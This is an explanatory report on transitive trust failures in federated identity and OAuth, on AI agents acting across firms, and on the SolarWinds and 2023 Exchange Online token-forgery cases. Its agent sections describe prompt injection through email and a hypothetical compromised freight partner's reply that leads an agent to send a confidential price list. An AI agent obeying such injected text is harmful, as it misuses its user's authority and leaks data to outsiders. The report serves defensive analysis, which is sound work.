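# Transitive trust failures when AI agents act across organizational boundaries

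## How organizations come to trust each other's users, software and AI agents

Organizations usually rely on other organizations to vouch for the outside people and programs that enter their systems, instead of checking each one themselves. For example, a supplier's engineers sign in to a customer's portal with their own company accounts, or a sales team lets a scheduling application read its calendars. An AI agent, which is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks for someone by acting in other systems, may place an order with a firm its user has never dealt with. An organization that trusts a vendor in this way also depends on the vendor's hosting provider, its software suppliers, and the other firms whose programs the vendor lets in. This is transitive trust, in which an organization depends on parties it did not choose because a party it did choose trusts them.

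The problem is older than AI agents. In the SolarWinds intrusions of 2020, attackers entered organizations' own networks through tampered software, then forged tokens that gave them access to cloud services. A token is a digital credential that states who its holder is or what its holder may do. In 2023, attackers used forged tokens to steal mail from Exchange Online. Neither case involved an AI agent, but agents now present the same sort of tokens to the same sort of services, so they are subject to the same weaknesses as well as some new ones.

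### How a sign-in crosses from one organization to another

In federated identity, one organization relies on another to identify a user or program. The identity provider checks who the user or program is and issues a token confirming it, and the relying service grants access based on that token. Suppose an employee opens a project-planning site that her employer subscribes to. The site sends her browser to the employer's identity provider, which checks her password and any second factor, then issues a token signed with a secret key that nobody else should hold. The site checks the token and lets her in without receiving her password.

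The OpenID Foundation's *OpenID Connect Core 1.0*, a widely used specification for this exchange, requires the token to name its issuer, the user, the service it is for, and when it was issued and expires. The site must check these fields before letting the user in. A separate credential, the access token, carries the scope, which is the set of actions and data the token covers. A program presents the access token each time it requests data. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, guidance from the internet standards body IETF, requires the service receiving the request to check every time that the access token was meant for that service and that action.

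| Check | What the relying service compares | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The mark on the token against the identity provider's known key | Anyone can write a token that names any user |
| Issuer | The issuer named in the token against the provider the service agreed to accept | A genuine token from some other provider, even one that an attacker runs, opens the account |
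| Intended recipient | The recipient named in the token against the service's own identifier | A dishonest or compromised service can reuse its visitors' tokens elsewhere |
| Expiry | The expiry time against the clock | A token copied from an old log file works indefinitely |
| Scope | The requested action and data against what the token covers | A token issued for reading a calendar can delete mail |

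The specification requires an exact match on the issuer because a user's identifier is unique only within one identity provider. Two providers can each have a user 248, and a site that checked only the number would treat them as the same person. The specification is less strict about signatures, and lets a site rely on the connection's certificate instead if the token comes directly from the identity provider over an encrypted connection.

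A token that passes all five checks was signed with the identity provider's key, but the identity provider may not have meant to sign it. Someone who has stolen the key can issue tokens with the right issuer, recipient, expiry and scope, and the relying service will not detect anything wrong. *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020), an advisory from the US National Security Agency, described attackers who had done this and could impersonate any legitimate user of the system. The advisory added that this was not a flaw in the design of federation. Federation depends on the components that authenticate people, assign privileges and sign tokens, and an attacker who controls one of them can abuse the trust that others place in the whole system.

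A thief can also steal an existing token. By default, OpenID Connect issues bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. The IETF recommends tokens that work only if the presenter also proves possession of a particular secret. This stops a thief who finds a token in a log, but does little against one who has taken over the machine that holds both the token and the secret.

### Letting an application in without a password

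OAuth is the common standard that lets a user or administrator authorize an application to act in another service without giving it a password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with sharing passwords. The application had to store the password, typically in readable form, and got far more access than it needed. The user could cut off one application only by changing the password, which cut off all the others too. A break-in at any one application exposed the password and all the data it protected. Hardt gives the example of a printing service that needs someone's photographs from a photo-sharing site. Under OAuth, the owner signs in at a server that the photo site trusts, and this server gives the printing service its own credential, which allows access only to the photographs.

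With a business application the sequence runs like this:

1. The vendor's application sends the user to the identity provider (the "authorization server" in OAuth documents) with a request that names the application and the scopes it wants.
2. The identity provider signs the user in and displays a consent screen. The details that matter on it, according to Microsoft, are the list of permissions and the information about the application's publisher.
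3. If the user agrees, the identity provider records a consent grant and sends the application a temporary code.
4. The application's server exchanges the code, together with proof of its own identity, for an access token and often a refresh token, a long-lived token for obtaining new access tokens.
5. The application presents the access token to the relying service whenever it needs data. Once the access token expires, the application sends the refresh token to the identity provider and receives a fresh one, without asking the user again.
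6. The vendor keeps the refresh token in storage, so that the application can go on working overnight, or months after the user has forgotten it.

Stored refresh tokens make a vendor worth attacking, and the IETF calls them an attractive target because they represent all the access the user granted to the application. An application that runs on a vendor's servers has to identify itself when it uses a refresh token, so a thief also needs the application's own secret. But the vendor needs both to run its product, and may well keep the secret and every customer's tokens where a single break-in could expose them all.

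Revocation, or cancelling a token or consent grant before it expires, is less automatic than most users would guess. The IETF permits identity providers to cancel refresh tokens when a user changes her password or logs out, but does not require it. It also advises that refresh tokens expire after a period of disuse, but a token never reaches that limit if an application or a thief uses it every night.

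### Acting for a user, acting alone and passing for the user

Two applications can hold a permission with the same name but have very different access. In Microsoft's example, if a user grants an application the Files.Read.All permission, it acts on her behalf and can read only the files she could open herself. If the application holds the permission in its own right, with nobody signed in, it can read every file in the tenant, the customer organization's separate area within a shared cloud service. An ordinary user therefore generally cannot consent to this second kind of permission; an administrator has to. An administrator can also consent on behalf of every user at once, so a single approval can cover the whole company even where each request still runs under an individual user's name.

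*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes between impersonation and delegation, two ways an application can act for someone once it has permission. When an application impersonates an employee, the relying service cannot distinguish it from her. When it acts by delegation, it keeps its own identity, and its token names both the employee and the application. Suppose an application opens four thousand files at three in the morning while impersonating an employee. The record shows that she opened them, and an investigator needs other evidence to establish that she didn't, whereas a record made under delegation would name the application.

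Token exchange lets a service that has received a token trade it for a new one suited to the next service it calls, ideally with narrower permissions. The exchange does not link the two tokens, as Jones and colleagues note, so cancelling the original does not generally cancel the new one unless a particular deployment adds that feature. Later participants in a delegation chain (the sequence of people, programs and agents through which authority passes before an action) can therefore keep their authority after someone has revoked it earlier in the chain.

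### The confused deputy

Even when tokens are valid and checks work, a failure that computer scientists have known about since the 1970s can still occur. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, the program that translates customers' code, kept usage statistics in its home directory, so it had permission to write files there. Customers could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the write, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

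Hardy could find no faulty line of code. The code that wrote the output was correct when written, and became wrong when someone gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated purpose. The compiler then drew authority from both its own licence and the customer's, and could not specify which one it was using. Tymshare patched the system so that a program could switch between two authorities, but soon found programs that needed more than two. Hardy preferred to have the customer pass the compiler a capability instead of a bare name. A capability is an object that identifies a file and carries the right to write to it, so a customer without that right would have no capability to pass.

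A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic for connecting AI applications to tools and data, has rules against one form of this. Its *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a tool server to reject any token not issued for that server. To call another service, the server must obtain a separate token rather than pass on one it has received. These rules apply only where a developer has enabled authorization, which the specification's previous revision makes optional (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

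### What AI agents change

A conventional integration between two companies does what its programmers wrote, so an administrator who lets a calendar tool send mail can find out in advance what mail it will send. With an agent, the consent screen lists the same scopes, but the administrator learns much less about what the agent will do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares an agent with a service account, the usual account for a program, and finds the agent worse because it chooses its actions at run time, from inputs its developer never saw, and can delegate to other agents. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, trace the difficulty to the number of parties involved. The person who asked for the task, the program that picked the action, the system that holds the credentials and the service that receives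 the request may all be different, and permission to act has to remain valid as the request passes between them.

Agents also accumulate permissions. A useful assistant can read the mailbox, open the files and update the customer database, and what it can safely do with one permission depends on what it has just done with another. *Bounded Agents* (2026) argues that existing standards miss this because they determine whether an application may act for a user when a token is issued, and don't account for what the application has done since. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and to send an email, but sending the email after reading the file may be out of bounds.

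The credentials behind these grants often don't identify individual agents. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures that put the share of organizations treating agents as separate identities at only 21.9%, while 45.6% run them on shared keys and others let them borrow human credentials. An essay published by O'Reilly points out that when three agents use the same service account, the logs don't show which one took an action.

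Hardy's compiler took instructions from whoever ran it, but a language model takes them from text, and an agent reads a lot of text that its user did not write. Surapani and colleagues treat an email inbox as both a resource that the agent needs permission to read and a channel through which an outsider can address the agent. If the agent obeys an instruction in a message, the sender uses the mailbox owner's authority without holding an account or a token. This is usually called prompt injection. Surapani and colleagues classify it as a variant of the confused deputy, which seems right. That classification implies that a better-behaved model is only part of the solution, because somebody still has to check each action against what the user delegated.

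Requests from other agents are a special case of such text. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an agent that lacks a permission can ask one that has it, which complies because the request looks legitimate. Any system with delegation is vulnerable to this, but models are more so because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind a prompt. OAuth offers limited help because its designers had in mind a person who clicks "Allow" and a single application that receives a token. The O'Reilly essay observes that when that application passes part of the job to another agent, the other agent either reuses the original token, which grants too much access, or works without one, which leaves no record of who authorized the work. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) likewise says that OAuth was not designed to handle delegation between agents efficiently.

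Tabata and Otsuka and colleagues disagree about how much of this is new. In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, written for the Agentic AI Foundation, Tabata (2026) holds that identity specialists have known about long-running access, trust among many parties and credentials tied to their issuers for years, and that agents mainly require applying the established rules consistently. Otsuka and colleagues argue, in effect, that identity infrastructure for agents needs to be designed from first principles. The two mostly address different parts of the delegation chain. Tabata's examples concern a connection between an application, a tool server and the server that issues its tokens, where the existing checks still work. Otsuka and colleagues concede that OAuth handles one step of delegation well, but object to how it handles later steps. Their objection supports a demand for new standards for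 delegation chains, but it does not show that nothing built for humans can be extended.

### A chain of three firms

In a hypothetical case, an employee of pump maker A uses an AI shipping agent sold by vendor B. She signs in through A's identity provider and gives the agent permission to read her email and the company files she can open. She then asks it to send a replacement pump to a customer abroad. The agent finds the address in an email and the dimensions in a spreadsheet, then calls the booking agent of a freight company, C, which has a contract with B but not with A. C's agent checks B's credential, reserves space on a truck and replies that customs will require an invoice. B's agent fetches the invoice from A's files and sends it to C's agent.

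| Who relies on whom | For what | Who can revoke what |
|---|---|---|
| B on A's identity provider | That the user really is an employee of A | A can disable her account; B can end her session |
| A on B | To use the mail and file grant only for her tasks, and to guard the refresh token | She or A's administrator can cancel the consent grant |
| C on B | That a genuine customer of B wants the shipment | C can cancel B's credential |
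| B on C | To book honestly and to send replies that are safe for B's agent to read | B can stop calling C |
| A on C | To protect the invoice | A can revoke nothing, having never issued C a credential |

Although nothing has gone wrong here, A's document is now at C, a company with which A has no relationship. A's file service recorded B's application opening an invoice but not where the invoice went. C sees a valid credential from B and has to rely on B's claim that somebody at A asked for a truck. Only B can see both exchanges. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes establishing who acts on whose behalf from limiting the authority passed to each agent, and C can do neither for the employee at A.

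Suppose an intruder at C makes C's reply ask for A's price list along with the invoice. C has no right to the price list, but the employee can open it, so B's agent can too. If the agent complies, A's file service receives a request with a valid signature, the right issuer and recipient, an unexpired token and a scope that covers the file. The agent has become a confused deputy, and only B could have stopped it, by comparing the request with the task the employee set.

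One remedy is to narrow access at each handoff, so that each agent gets only what its task requires. In the O'Reilly essay's example, a payer asks a bookkeeping agent to make a payment, and the bookkeeping agent passes the request to a banking agent. Only the banking agent needs the power to move money. In the pump example, B's agent would get access to one invoice for one shipment. The essay's author, who has a stake in the matter because they are developing a protocol for credentials of this kind, says that almost no current tooling enforces such narrowing by default.

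Suppose A notices and its administrator cancels B's consent grant. B's agent can no longer obtain new access tokens, although one issued a few minutes earlier may keep working until it expires. The truck will still come, because C acted on B's credential, not A's. Work already under way may continue too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that a revocation has to interrupt agents mid-task, which a permission check at the start of a task cannot do, and that sub-agents can keep running after someone shuts down the agent supervising them.

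### Five links at two percent

Firm A's data in this example depends on at least five outside parties: its identity provider, the cloud service that holds its files, vendor B, the company whose AI model B's agent uses, and C. Assume, for illustration, that each has a 2% chance of being compromised in a given year, that these events are independent, and that any one compromise is enough to expose A. The chance that none is compromised that year is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%, so the chance that at least one is compromised is about 9.6%. With ten parties, it would be about 18.3%.

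Independence is a poor assumption because links share hosting companies and software, and a break-in at one can supply the credentials for the next. The IETF points out that an attacker who compromises one server may find tokens there that other servers will accept. For A alone, this dependence can lower the chance of any failure. If each link's overall chance of failing stays at 2%, the chance that at least one of the five fails can't exceed 10%, which is barely above the figure for independent links, and it would be only 2% if the five always failed together. These percentages don't measure how large a failure would be.

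If 300 companies each had a 2% yearly chance of exposure through their shipping vendor, about six would be exposed in an average year. If each company had its own vendor and the vendors failed independently, the chance of a year with no exposures would be 0.98³⁰⁰, or roughly 0.2%, and a year in which all 300 were exposed would be practically impossible. If all 300 used B, and B kept their refresh tokens in one store where a single breach could expose them all, the average would still be six a year, but all 300 would be exposed together in about two years out of 100 and none in the other 98.

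The 2% figure is doubtful for a vendor like that. A store of tokens for 300 companies justifies far more effort from an attacker than a store for one, although B can also afford better defences than a small firm could. If B is breached, 300 security teams will want its logs at the same time, because the attacker will have used valid tokens and the teams' own records may show little except what looks like normal activity by B's application.

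## SolarWinds, 2020: forged sign-in tokens

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software monitors and manages other organizations' networks. In the spring of 2020, nearly 18,000 of its customers may have received an Orion update containing a back door, a hidden program that lets intruders in. The US government attributed the operation to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. At some organizations, the intruders took control of the system that verified staff identities and forged sign-in tokens that Microsoft's cloud accepted as genuine. No AI agent took part, so the case is evidence only about identity systems.

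### From a software update to an administrator's powers

The intruders were inside SolarWinds's network as early as January 2019, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. They first put test code into Orion. In February 2020 they added malicious code to a file that went into several updates, which customers could download from late March to early June.

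SolarWinds signed the file with its own certificate, according to the alert *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (2020) from CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. A customer who checked the signature would have correctly concluded that the update came from SolarWinds, but the valid signature, like a valid token, did not show that the signer knew what it was signing.

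Once installed, the file lay dormant for about two weeks and then collected information about the system it was on. Some copies contacted servers the intruders controlled, and the intruders used the information they received to decide which organizations to pursue. Orion gave them a strong starting position because administrators commonly grant it wide privileges so it can monitor everything it manages.

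Orion was only one of the ways the intruders got in. CISA found that they had entered some networks by guessing passwords or using poorly secured administrator credentials, and it was investigating token abuse at organizations where it had found no compromised copy of Orion. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate committee in *Strengthening the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Smith, 2021) that the intruders may have used up to a dozen means of entry. An organization that had never bought anything from SolarWinds could therefore still have faced forged tokens.

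### Two ways from the local network into the cloud

Many of Microsoft's customers ran an identity provider on their own servers and kept their mail in Microsoft's cloud. They connected the two through SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language), a 2002 standard for federated sign-in. The NSA's advisory of December 2020 described two patterns of abuse, both of which begin after the intruder has gained privileged access to the organization's local network (summary reproduced in Schneier, *NSA on Authentication Hacks (Related to SolarWinds Breach)*).

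In the first pattern, intruders steal the identity provider's signing key and use it to forge tokens for any user. If they can't get the key, they try to gain enough privileges in the organization's cloud tenant to add a new trust relationship, so the cloud service also accepts tokens signed with their own key. CISA believed that this had happened in one incident it responded to. It warned that the organization might not see the resulting sign-ins, because they could take place outside its known systems.

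In the second pattern, intruders who control a global administrator account, which has the widest powers in a cloud tenant, add a new credential to an application that already has access to data. They can then sign in as the application without forging a token, often to read mail. This gives them the permissions an administrator approved for the application, and automated reading by a known application draws less suspicion than the same reading by a person. These applications were ordinary programs, but an AI agent that works with nobody signed in needs the same kind of identity, and an intruder could misuse it in the same way however well its model behaved.

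The first pattern could lead to the second. CISA's *Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity in Microsoft Cloud Environments* describes how the intruders used a forged token to pose as a privileged cloud user, then attached credentials to existing applications so that they could get in without forging more tokens.

### Why Microsoft's cloud accepted the tokens

The forged tokens carried a valid signature, although the identity provider had never checked the identity of the employee they named. Microsoft's cloud could not detect this from the token. CISA called such tokens "unauthorized but valid". A second factor could help keep an intruder from becoming an administrator in the first place, but it did not protect against forged tokens, because the cloud service relied on the identity provider to check that factor and accepted the signed token as proof.

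In his written answers to the senators, *Questions for the Record* (2021), Smith said that the forged tokens "worked as intended" and that the intruders had exploited no vulnerability in any Microsoft product. But he blamed an "inherent weakness" in SAML and said Microsoft had long encouraged customers to adopt newer technology such as OAuth. The NSA's view that the design was not at fault fits the facts better. A thief who holds an OpenID Connect provider's signing key can forge tokens just as well, so a newer protocol would not have been enough.

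Smith's other suggestion, to move the identity provider into the cloud, would keep the key out of reach of an intruder in the customer's own network. It would also make many customers depend on keys that the cloud company holds, and in 2023 intruders used a stolen Microsoft key to forge tokens for Exchange Online. A key stolen from one customer does less damage, because the thief can forge tokens only for that customer's users. But those tokens can give access to every service that trusts the customer's identity provider, and CISA listed travel, timecard and file storage systems as well as email.

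Someone with both the identity provider's records and the cloud service's records could have spotted the forgeries. An identity provider logs each genuine token it issues, so a cloud sign-in with no matching entry is suspicious, and CISA advised investigators to compare the two. But the sign-in records were in Microsoft's cloud, and the issuing records were on the customer's servers, which Microsoft could not inspect. Microsoft also acknowledged that its programs were not set up to detect the theft of identity tools for cloud access, according to Claims Journal's *Critics Say Microsoft Failed to Shore Up Defenses* (2021).

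### How FireEye found the intruders

FireEye, a security company that used Orion, was the first victim to notice the breach. In late November 2020 it received an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone for sign-in codes. FireEye's chief executive explained in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia* (2021) that such registrations are common when a popular new phone comes out. FireEye followed up anyway and found that the employee had not registered the phone.

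Dark Reading's *Mandia Alerted NSA on FireEye's SolarWinds Breach* (2021) reported that Mandia went to the NSA just before Thanksgiving. FireEye contacted Microsoft just after the holiday. It announced the breach on December 8, before it knew how the intruders had got in. After exhausting virtually every other lead, its investigators took the Orion software apart and found the implant. They told SolarWinds on December 12. On December 13 they published their findings, and CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect affected Orion systems. The US securities regulator later sued SolarWinds.

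FireEye's alert came about eight months after the first tainted update and nearly two years after the earliest reported break-in at SolarWinds. Mandia said other victims did not know anything was wrong until the police or a business partner told them. Smith said that in every case where Microsoft notified a customer, Microsoft had been the first to recognize the compromise. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2021), the deputy national security adviser Anne Neuberger said that US intelligence agencies largely could not see into private networks, and that the intruders had made detection harder by launching the operation from inside the United States.

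Investigators also lost evidence because of the delay. CISA noted that Microsoft's standard business licence kept audit records for 90 days. Unless it had saved copies elsewhere, an organization that began looking on December 13 could see back only to mid-September, three months after the tainted updates had stopped circulating. A more expensive licence kept records for a year, but buying it later did not restore deleted records. Microsoft later offered government customers its advanced logging free for a year.

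### How many victims, and how many forgeries

SolarWinds estimated that the intruders compromised fewer than 100 of the nearly 18,000 customers that could have received the update, according to GAO. In February 2021, the White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The two counts may differ because the government's may include organizations that the intruders reached by other routes. Either count is well under 1% of the number of customers that could have received the back door.

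Microsoft notified 60 customers that the intruders had compromised them and had probably reached their data. Smith testified that the intruders had forged tokens in 15% of the cases Microsoft identified, which would be nine of the 60, and had obtained credentials by other methods in the rest. Microsoft could see only traffic between victims and its Office 365 service, so these figures leave out organizations where the intruders stayed on the local network or went into another company's cloud. Smith warned that focusing on the known victims would distort any analysis.

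The 15% figure mattered because senators wanted to know why Microsoft had not done more about a known danger. A Microsoft employee wrote in 2015 that anyone who obtained the signing certificate could easily impersonate a customer's identity server. In 2017, researchers at the security firm CyberArk published the forgery technique and named it Golden SAML. The NSA's advisory says attackers have used it since at least 2017, but Smith told the senators there was no evidence of its use in a real attack before SolarWinds. The NSA may have known of cases Microsoft had not seen, though the advisory's summary lists none from those years.

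Smith argued that forgery requires an administrator's powers, and that an intruder with those powers has many other methods available, so customers should spend their money on keeping intruders from gaining them. That is reasonable advice for a customer with a limited budget, especially as Microsoft found that most of the compromised federal agencies lacked basic protections such as multi-factor authentication. The argument is a weaker defence of Microsoft, which made both the cloud service and the identity software that many customers ran, and so was better placed than any single customer to build a tool that compared the two sets of records.

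What Microsoft knew is also disputed. Andrew Harris, a former employee, told ProPublica that the company made its decisions in its own interests and gave customers no chance to protect themselves. Harris said he had found the weakness and Microsoft had dismissed his warnings for financial reasons. Members of Congress repeatedly put that allegation to Smith at a 2024 hearing, TechTarget reported. Harris had by then joined CrowdStrike, a competitor, but Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings.

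### What a new signing key undoes

An organization that discovers forged tokens has to replace its signing key. Once a relying service stops accepting the old key, it rejects every token signed with that key, including any the intruders forge later. Replacing the key does not remove access that the intruders gained by other means or set up while the old key still worked.

| What the intruders may hold | Effect of a new signing key | What else the organization must do |
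|---|---|---|
| A copy of the old key | The key becomes useless at each service that stops accepting it | Update every service that trusted the old key |
| A session or access token obtained with a forged token | None; it may work until it expires | End sessions and revoke tokens |
| A trust relationship they added to the cloud tenant | None; it relies on a different key | Find it and remove it |
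| A credential they attached to a cloud application | None | Remove it and review the application's permissions |
| Administrator access to the local network | None; they may be able to steal the new key too | Remove them from the network, which may mean rebuilding it |
| Mail they have copied | None | Assess the harm, since nothing can recall the copies |

An organization that replaces the key before removing an intruder's administrator access may be giving the intruder a new key to steal. Smith pointed out that a hardware security module, a device that signs with a key but does not release it, can prevent that theft. However, an intruder with enough privileges in the cloud tenant can still add a trust relationship, a variation the NSA described for cases where the intruder cannot get the key.

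Marc Rogers of Okta, which sells a competing identity service, advised customers in *SAML Certificate Security* to replace signing secrets and privileged credentials as soon as possible. CISA went further, warning that fixing individual accounts or servers would probably not remove these intruders and that an organization with signs of token abuse should consider its whole identity system compromised. It said the safest course in many cases was to rebuild the entire environment.

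Neuberger called identity the part of a network "the hardest to clean up". The government had each of the nine agencies commission an independent review to confirm that the intruders were gone. Most reviews were finished by March 12, 2021, and the rest were due by the end of that month, according to the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2021). In January 2022, GAO still cautioned that the intruders might have undiscovered access to agency and company networks.

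## Microsoft Exchange Online, 2023: one stolen signing key

In May and June 2023, intruders read email at 22 organizations, including the US State and Commerce Departments, using tokens they had forged with one of Microsoft's own signing keys. The key worked for essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service, whereas a forged token in the SolarWinds intrusions had worked only for the customer whose sign-in system the intruders controlled. The main public report is by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private-sector experts that investigated major incidents. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) linked the intruders to the Chinese government. Microsoft called the group Storm-0558 at the time and now calls it Antique Typhoon. No AI agent was involved in the intrusions or in a related flaw that a researcher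 found in Microsoft's identity service in 2025.

### Two identity providers and one list of keys

Microsoft runs two identity providers. The older one handles consumer accounts, such as those on Outlook.com and Hotmail. The other, formerly called Azure Active Directory and now Entra ID, handles business and government accounts. Each has its own signing keys, and a key from one should not work for the other's users.

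Microsoft created the stolen key in 2016 for the consumer provider and planned to retire it in March 2021, but difficulties in strengthening the consumer key system delayed this. The company had automated the replacement of its enterprise keys but still replaced consumer keys by hand. In 2021 it stopped replacing consumer keys entirely after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. It had no automatic alert to staff about the age of active keys. Microsoft's services still accepted the key's signature in May 2023, 26 months after the planned retirement.

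An old consumer key should still have exposed only consumer mail. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains how it came to work for business mail too:

1. In September 2018, Microsoft began publishing a combined list of the keys that services use to check both providers' signatures. Customers had wanted applications that could accept both kinds of account.
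2. A signature that matched a key on the list now showed only that one of the two providers had signed the token. The relying service also had to check that it was the right provider for the account, and Microsoft said so in its documentation.
3. Microsoft supplied a shared software library for checking signatures, but did not add this second check to it.
4. In 2022, the mail service switched to the combined list. Its developers assumed that the library made every necessary check, so they did not add the missing one themselves.

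The mail service would then accept a token that named a State Department employee but carried the consumer provider's signature. It checked the signature correctly but did not perform the issuer check that the OpenID Connect specification requires.

Microsoft's account stresses the mail developers' mistaken assumption. The Board put more weight on the library, which Microsoft had not adequately updated to distinguish the two kinds of key. The Board's emphasis seems more useful, because Microsoft's partners used the same library and could easily have made the same assumption. Microsoft has since changed the library to make the check automatically.

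Wiz, a cloud security company, concluded that the key could sign tokens for many types of application besides mail. The Board agreed that the intruders could have used it against other Microsoft services, and against some other companies' applications that relied on Microsoft to identify their users. Those companies could have been exposed even if they kept no mail at Microsoft. Microsoft was confident that the intruders had used the key only against mail, and believed they had held back to avoid detection.

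### Counting the victims

Besides the 22 organizations, the intruders entered 503 personal accounts of people probably connected with those organizations. At least 391 of the personal accounts were in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China, a member of Congress, four foreign government bodies and three think tanks.

The intruders downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The department eventually identified 13 compromised accounts, some belonging to staff preparing the Secretary of State's visit to Beijing. The intruders opened six of the 13 between June 21 and June 24, after the department discovered the intrusion but before Microsoft worked out how to stop it.

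According to the Board, the intruders had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. The first known access was on May 15, and Microsoft blocked the forged tokens in its business webmail on June 27. Logs were usually kept for only 30 days, so the intrusion may have begun earlier.

In its first disclosure, on July 11, Microsoft (2023) said the intrusion had affected "approximately 25 organizations". The Board's figure of 22 is Microsoft's final count. Microsoft told the Board in November 2023 that the number of affected customers had not changed, which suggests that 25 was a rough early count, not that Microsoft had later cleared three organizations. Neither Microsoft's disclosure nor the Board's review explains the difference.

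### The alert called Big Yellow Taxi

The State Department noticed the intrusion through an alert rule that its own security staff had written, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi. The rule checked a log of mailbox access for unusual application behavior. The staff saw something unusual on June 15, and the rule produced several alerts on Friday, June 16. The activity could have been innocent, and the rule had raised false alarms before. The department rated the event as moderate but investigated, and contacted Microsoft that Friday.

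The log came only with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had bought. CISA's *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), a joint advisory with the FBI, noted that the log reveals activity that is otherwise hard to detect. CISA later simulated the email theft and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in the log. But the licence alone would not have been enough. The Board heard that few organizations analysed this very large log in detail, and that smaller ones would struggle to.

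Microsoft was better able to detect the forgeries than in 2020 because this time it held the records of both issued tokens and sign-ins. In the days after the State Department's call, its analysts compared the two and found that the credentials used at the mail service did not match any tokens the enterprise provider had issued (Microsoft, 2023). They had first assumed that malware was stealing genuine tokens from the department's devices. Following Microsoft's early advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made the same assumption and spent two days collecting victims' devices.

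On June 26 the analysts realized that the intruders were signing tokens with a consumer key. No Microsoft system signed tokens that way, so any such token had to be the intruders' work, which made the other victims much easier to find. Microsoft blocked the forged tokens in its business webmail the next day, finished replacing the key on June 29 and blocked its remaining use for consumer accounts on July 3. The Board dates the key's invalidation to June 24 but the discovery of its role to June 26, so Microsoft's dates are more plausible.

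Only Microsoft could have stopped the intrusion, since it controlled both the key and the faulty check. Passwords and second factors did not protect victims. Customers also struggled to learn what had happened. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that the intruders had taken its data on June 21, but logs later showed access from June 6. Microsoft turned on premium logging for the victims it had identified, but could not recover records it had never collected.

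Microsoft's July 11 statement told customers that if they had not heard from the company, its investigations indicated they were unaffected. Some people Microsoft had contacted mistook the message for spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought an email prompting him to change his password might be fraudulent, so he changed it without using the link. He learned of the intrusion a month later from the FBI, which eventually notified every account owner it had identified.

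### How the key got out

On September 6, 2023, Microsoft announced the end of its technical investigation and described a probable route for the theft. A consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and left a crash dump, a file that records what was in a program's memory. Because of a timing error, the file contained the key. Engineers moved the file from an isolated network to a debugging system on the corporate network, and Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who had access to that system. Microsoft no longer had logs that could show the theft.

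Microsoft had never found a crash dump with the key in it. It told the Board in November 2023 that it had recognized the error soon after publishing, but considered it "not material". It published a correction on March 12, 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. The correction kept the broader theory that operational errors had let the key leave the secure system and that the intruders had reached it through an engineer's account. By then Microsoft's staff had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption, and were still investigating.

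The Board rejected the claim that the error was immaterial, and its reasoning is persuasive. A customer who believes Microsoft has found and fixed the cause will judge the risk of staying differently from one who knows the cause is unknown. The Board also considered it unresolved whether the intruders had obtained other keys, although Microsoft had seen no sign that they had used any.

Microsoft suspects that the theft was connected to an intrusion into its corporate network between April and August 2021. It had bought Affirmed Networks, a 5G technology company, in 2020, and believes that Storm-0558 had compromised an Affirmed engineer's device before the purchase. Microsoft then gave the engineer corporate credentials, and the intruders captured a token from the device and used it to enter Microsoft's network. Microsoft has no direct evidence linking this intrusion to the stolen key. If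 the link is real, the security of the State Department's mail depended on a device at a company that Microsoft later bought.

### What would have stopped it

The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". This finding does not depend on how the key was stolen. If Microsoft had kept replacing consumer keys, or set up an alert for old ones, the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023. If the mail service had checked the issuer, the intruders could have read consumer mail but not the State Department's. The Board accepted that any one of these failings might be understandable alone, but concluded that together they showed an inadequate security culture.

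The Board also found that other large cloud providers had protections that Microsoft lacked. Google records many of the credentials it issues, so it can tell whether one that comes back is genuine. Amazon's customers sign each request with a signature that authorizes only one specific action, and each of Oracle's customers has its own pair of keys. The evidence for these practices came mainly from briefings by the companies, which compete with Microsoft, so these findings are less solid than those about Microsoft's errors. The Board recommended that CISA check the major providers' practices every year and publish the results.

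Some of the practices the Board recommended would have helped more than others. The table's last column combines the Board's caveats with limits that follow from how the protections work.

| Practice | Effect it could have had in 2023 | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Record each token and check it on arrival | The mail service would have rejected tokens Microsoft had not issued | Not possible for other companies' services that rely on the provider |
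| Replace keys often and automatically | The 2016 key would have been useless | A newly stolen key works until the next replacement |
| Use separate keys for separate customers | One theft would have exposed far fewer accounts | The affected customer remains exposed |
| Check tokens with one shared library | Every service would have applied the same issuer check | A mistake in the library affects every service |
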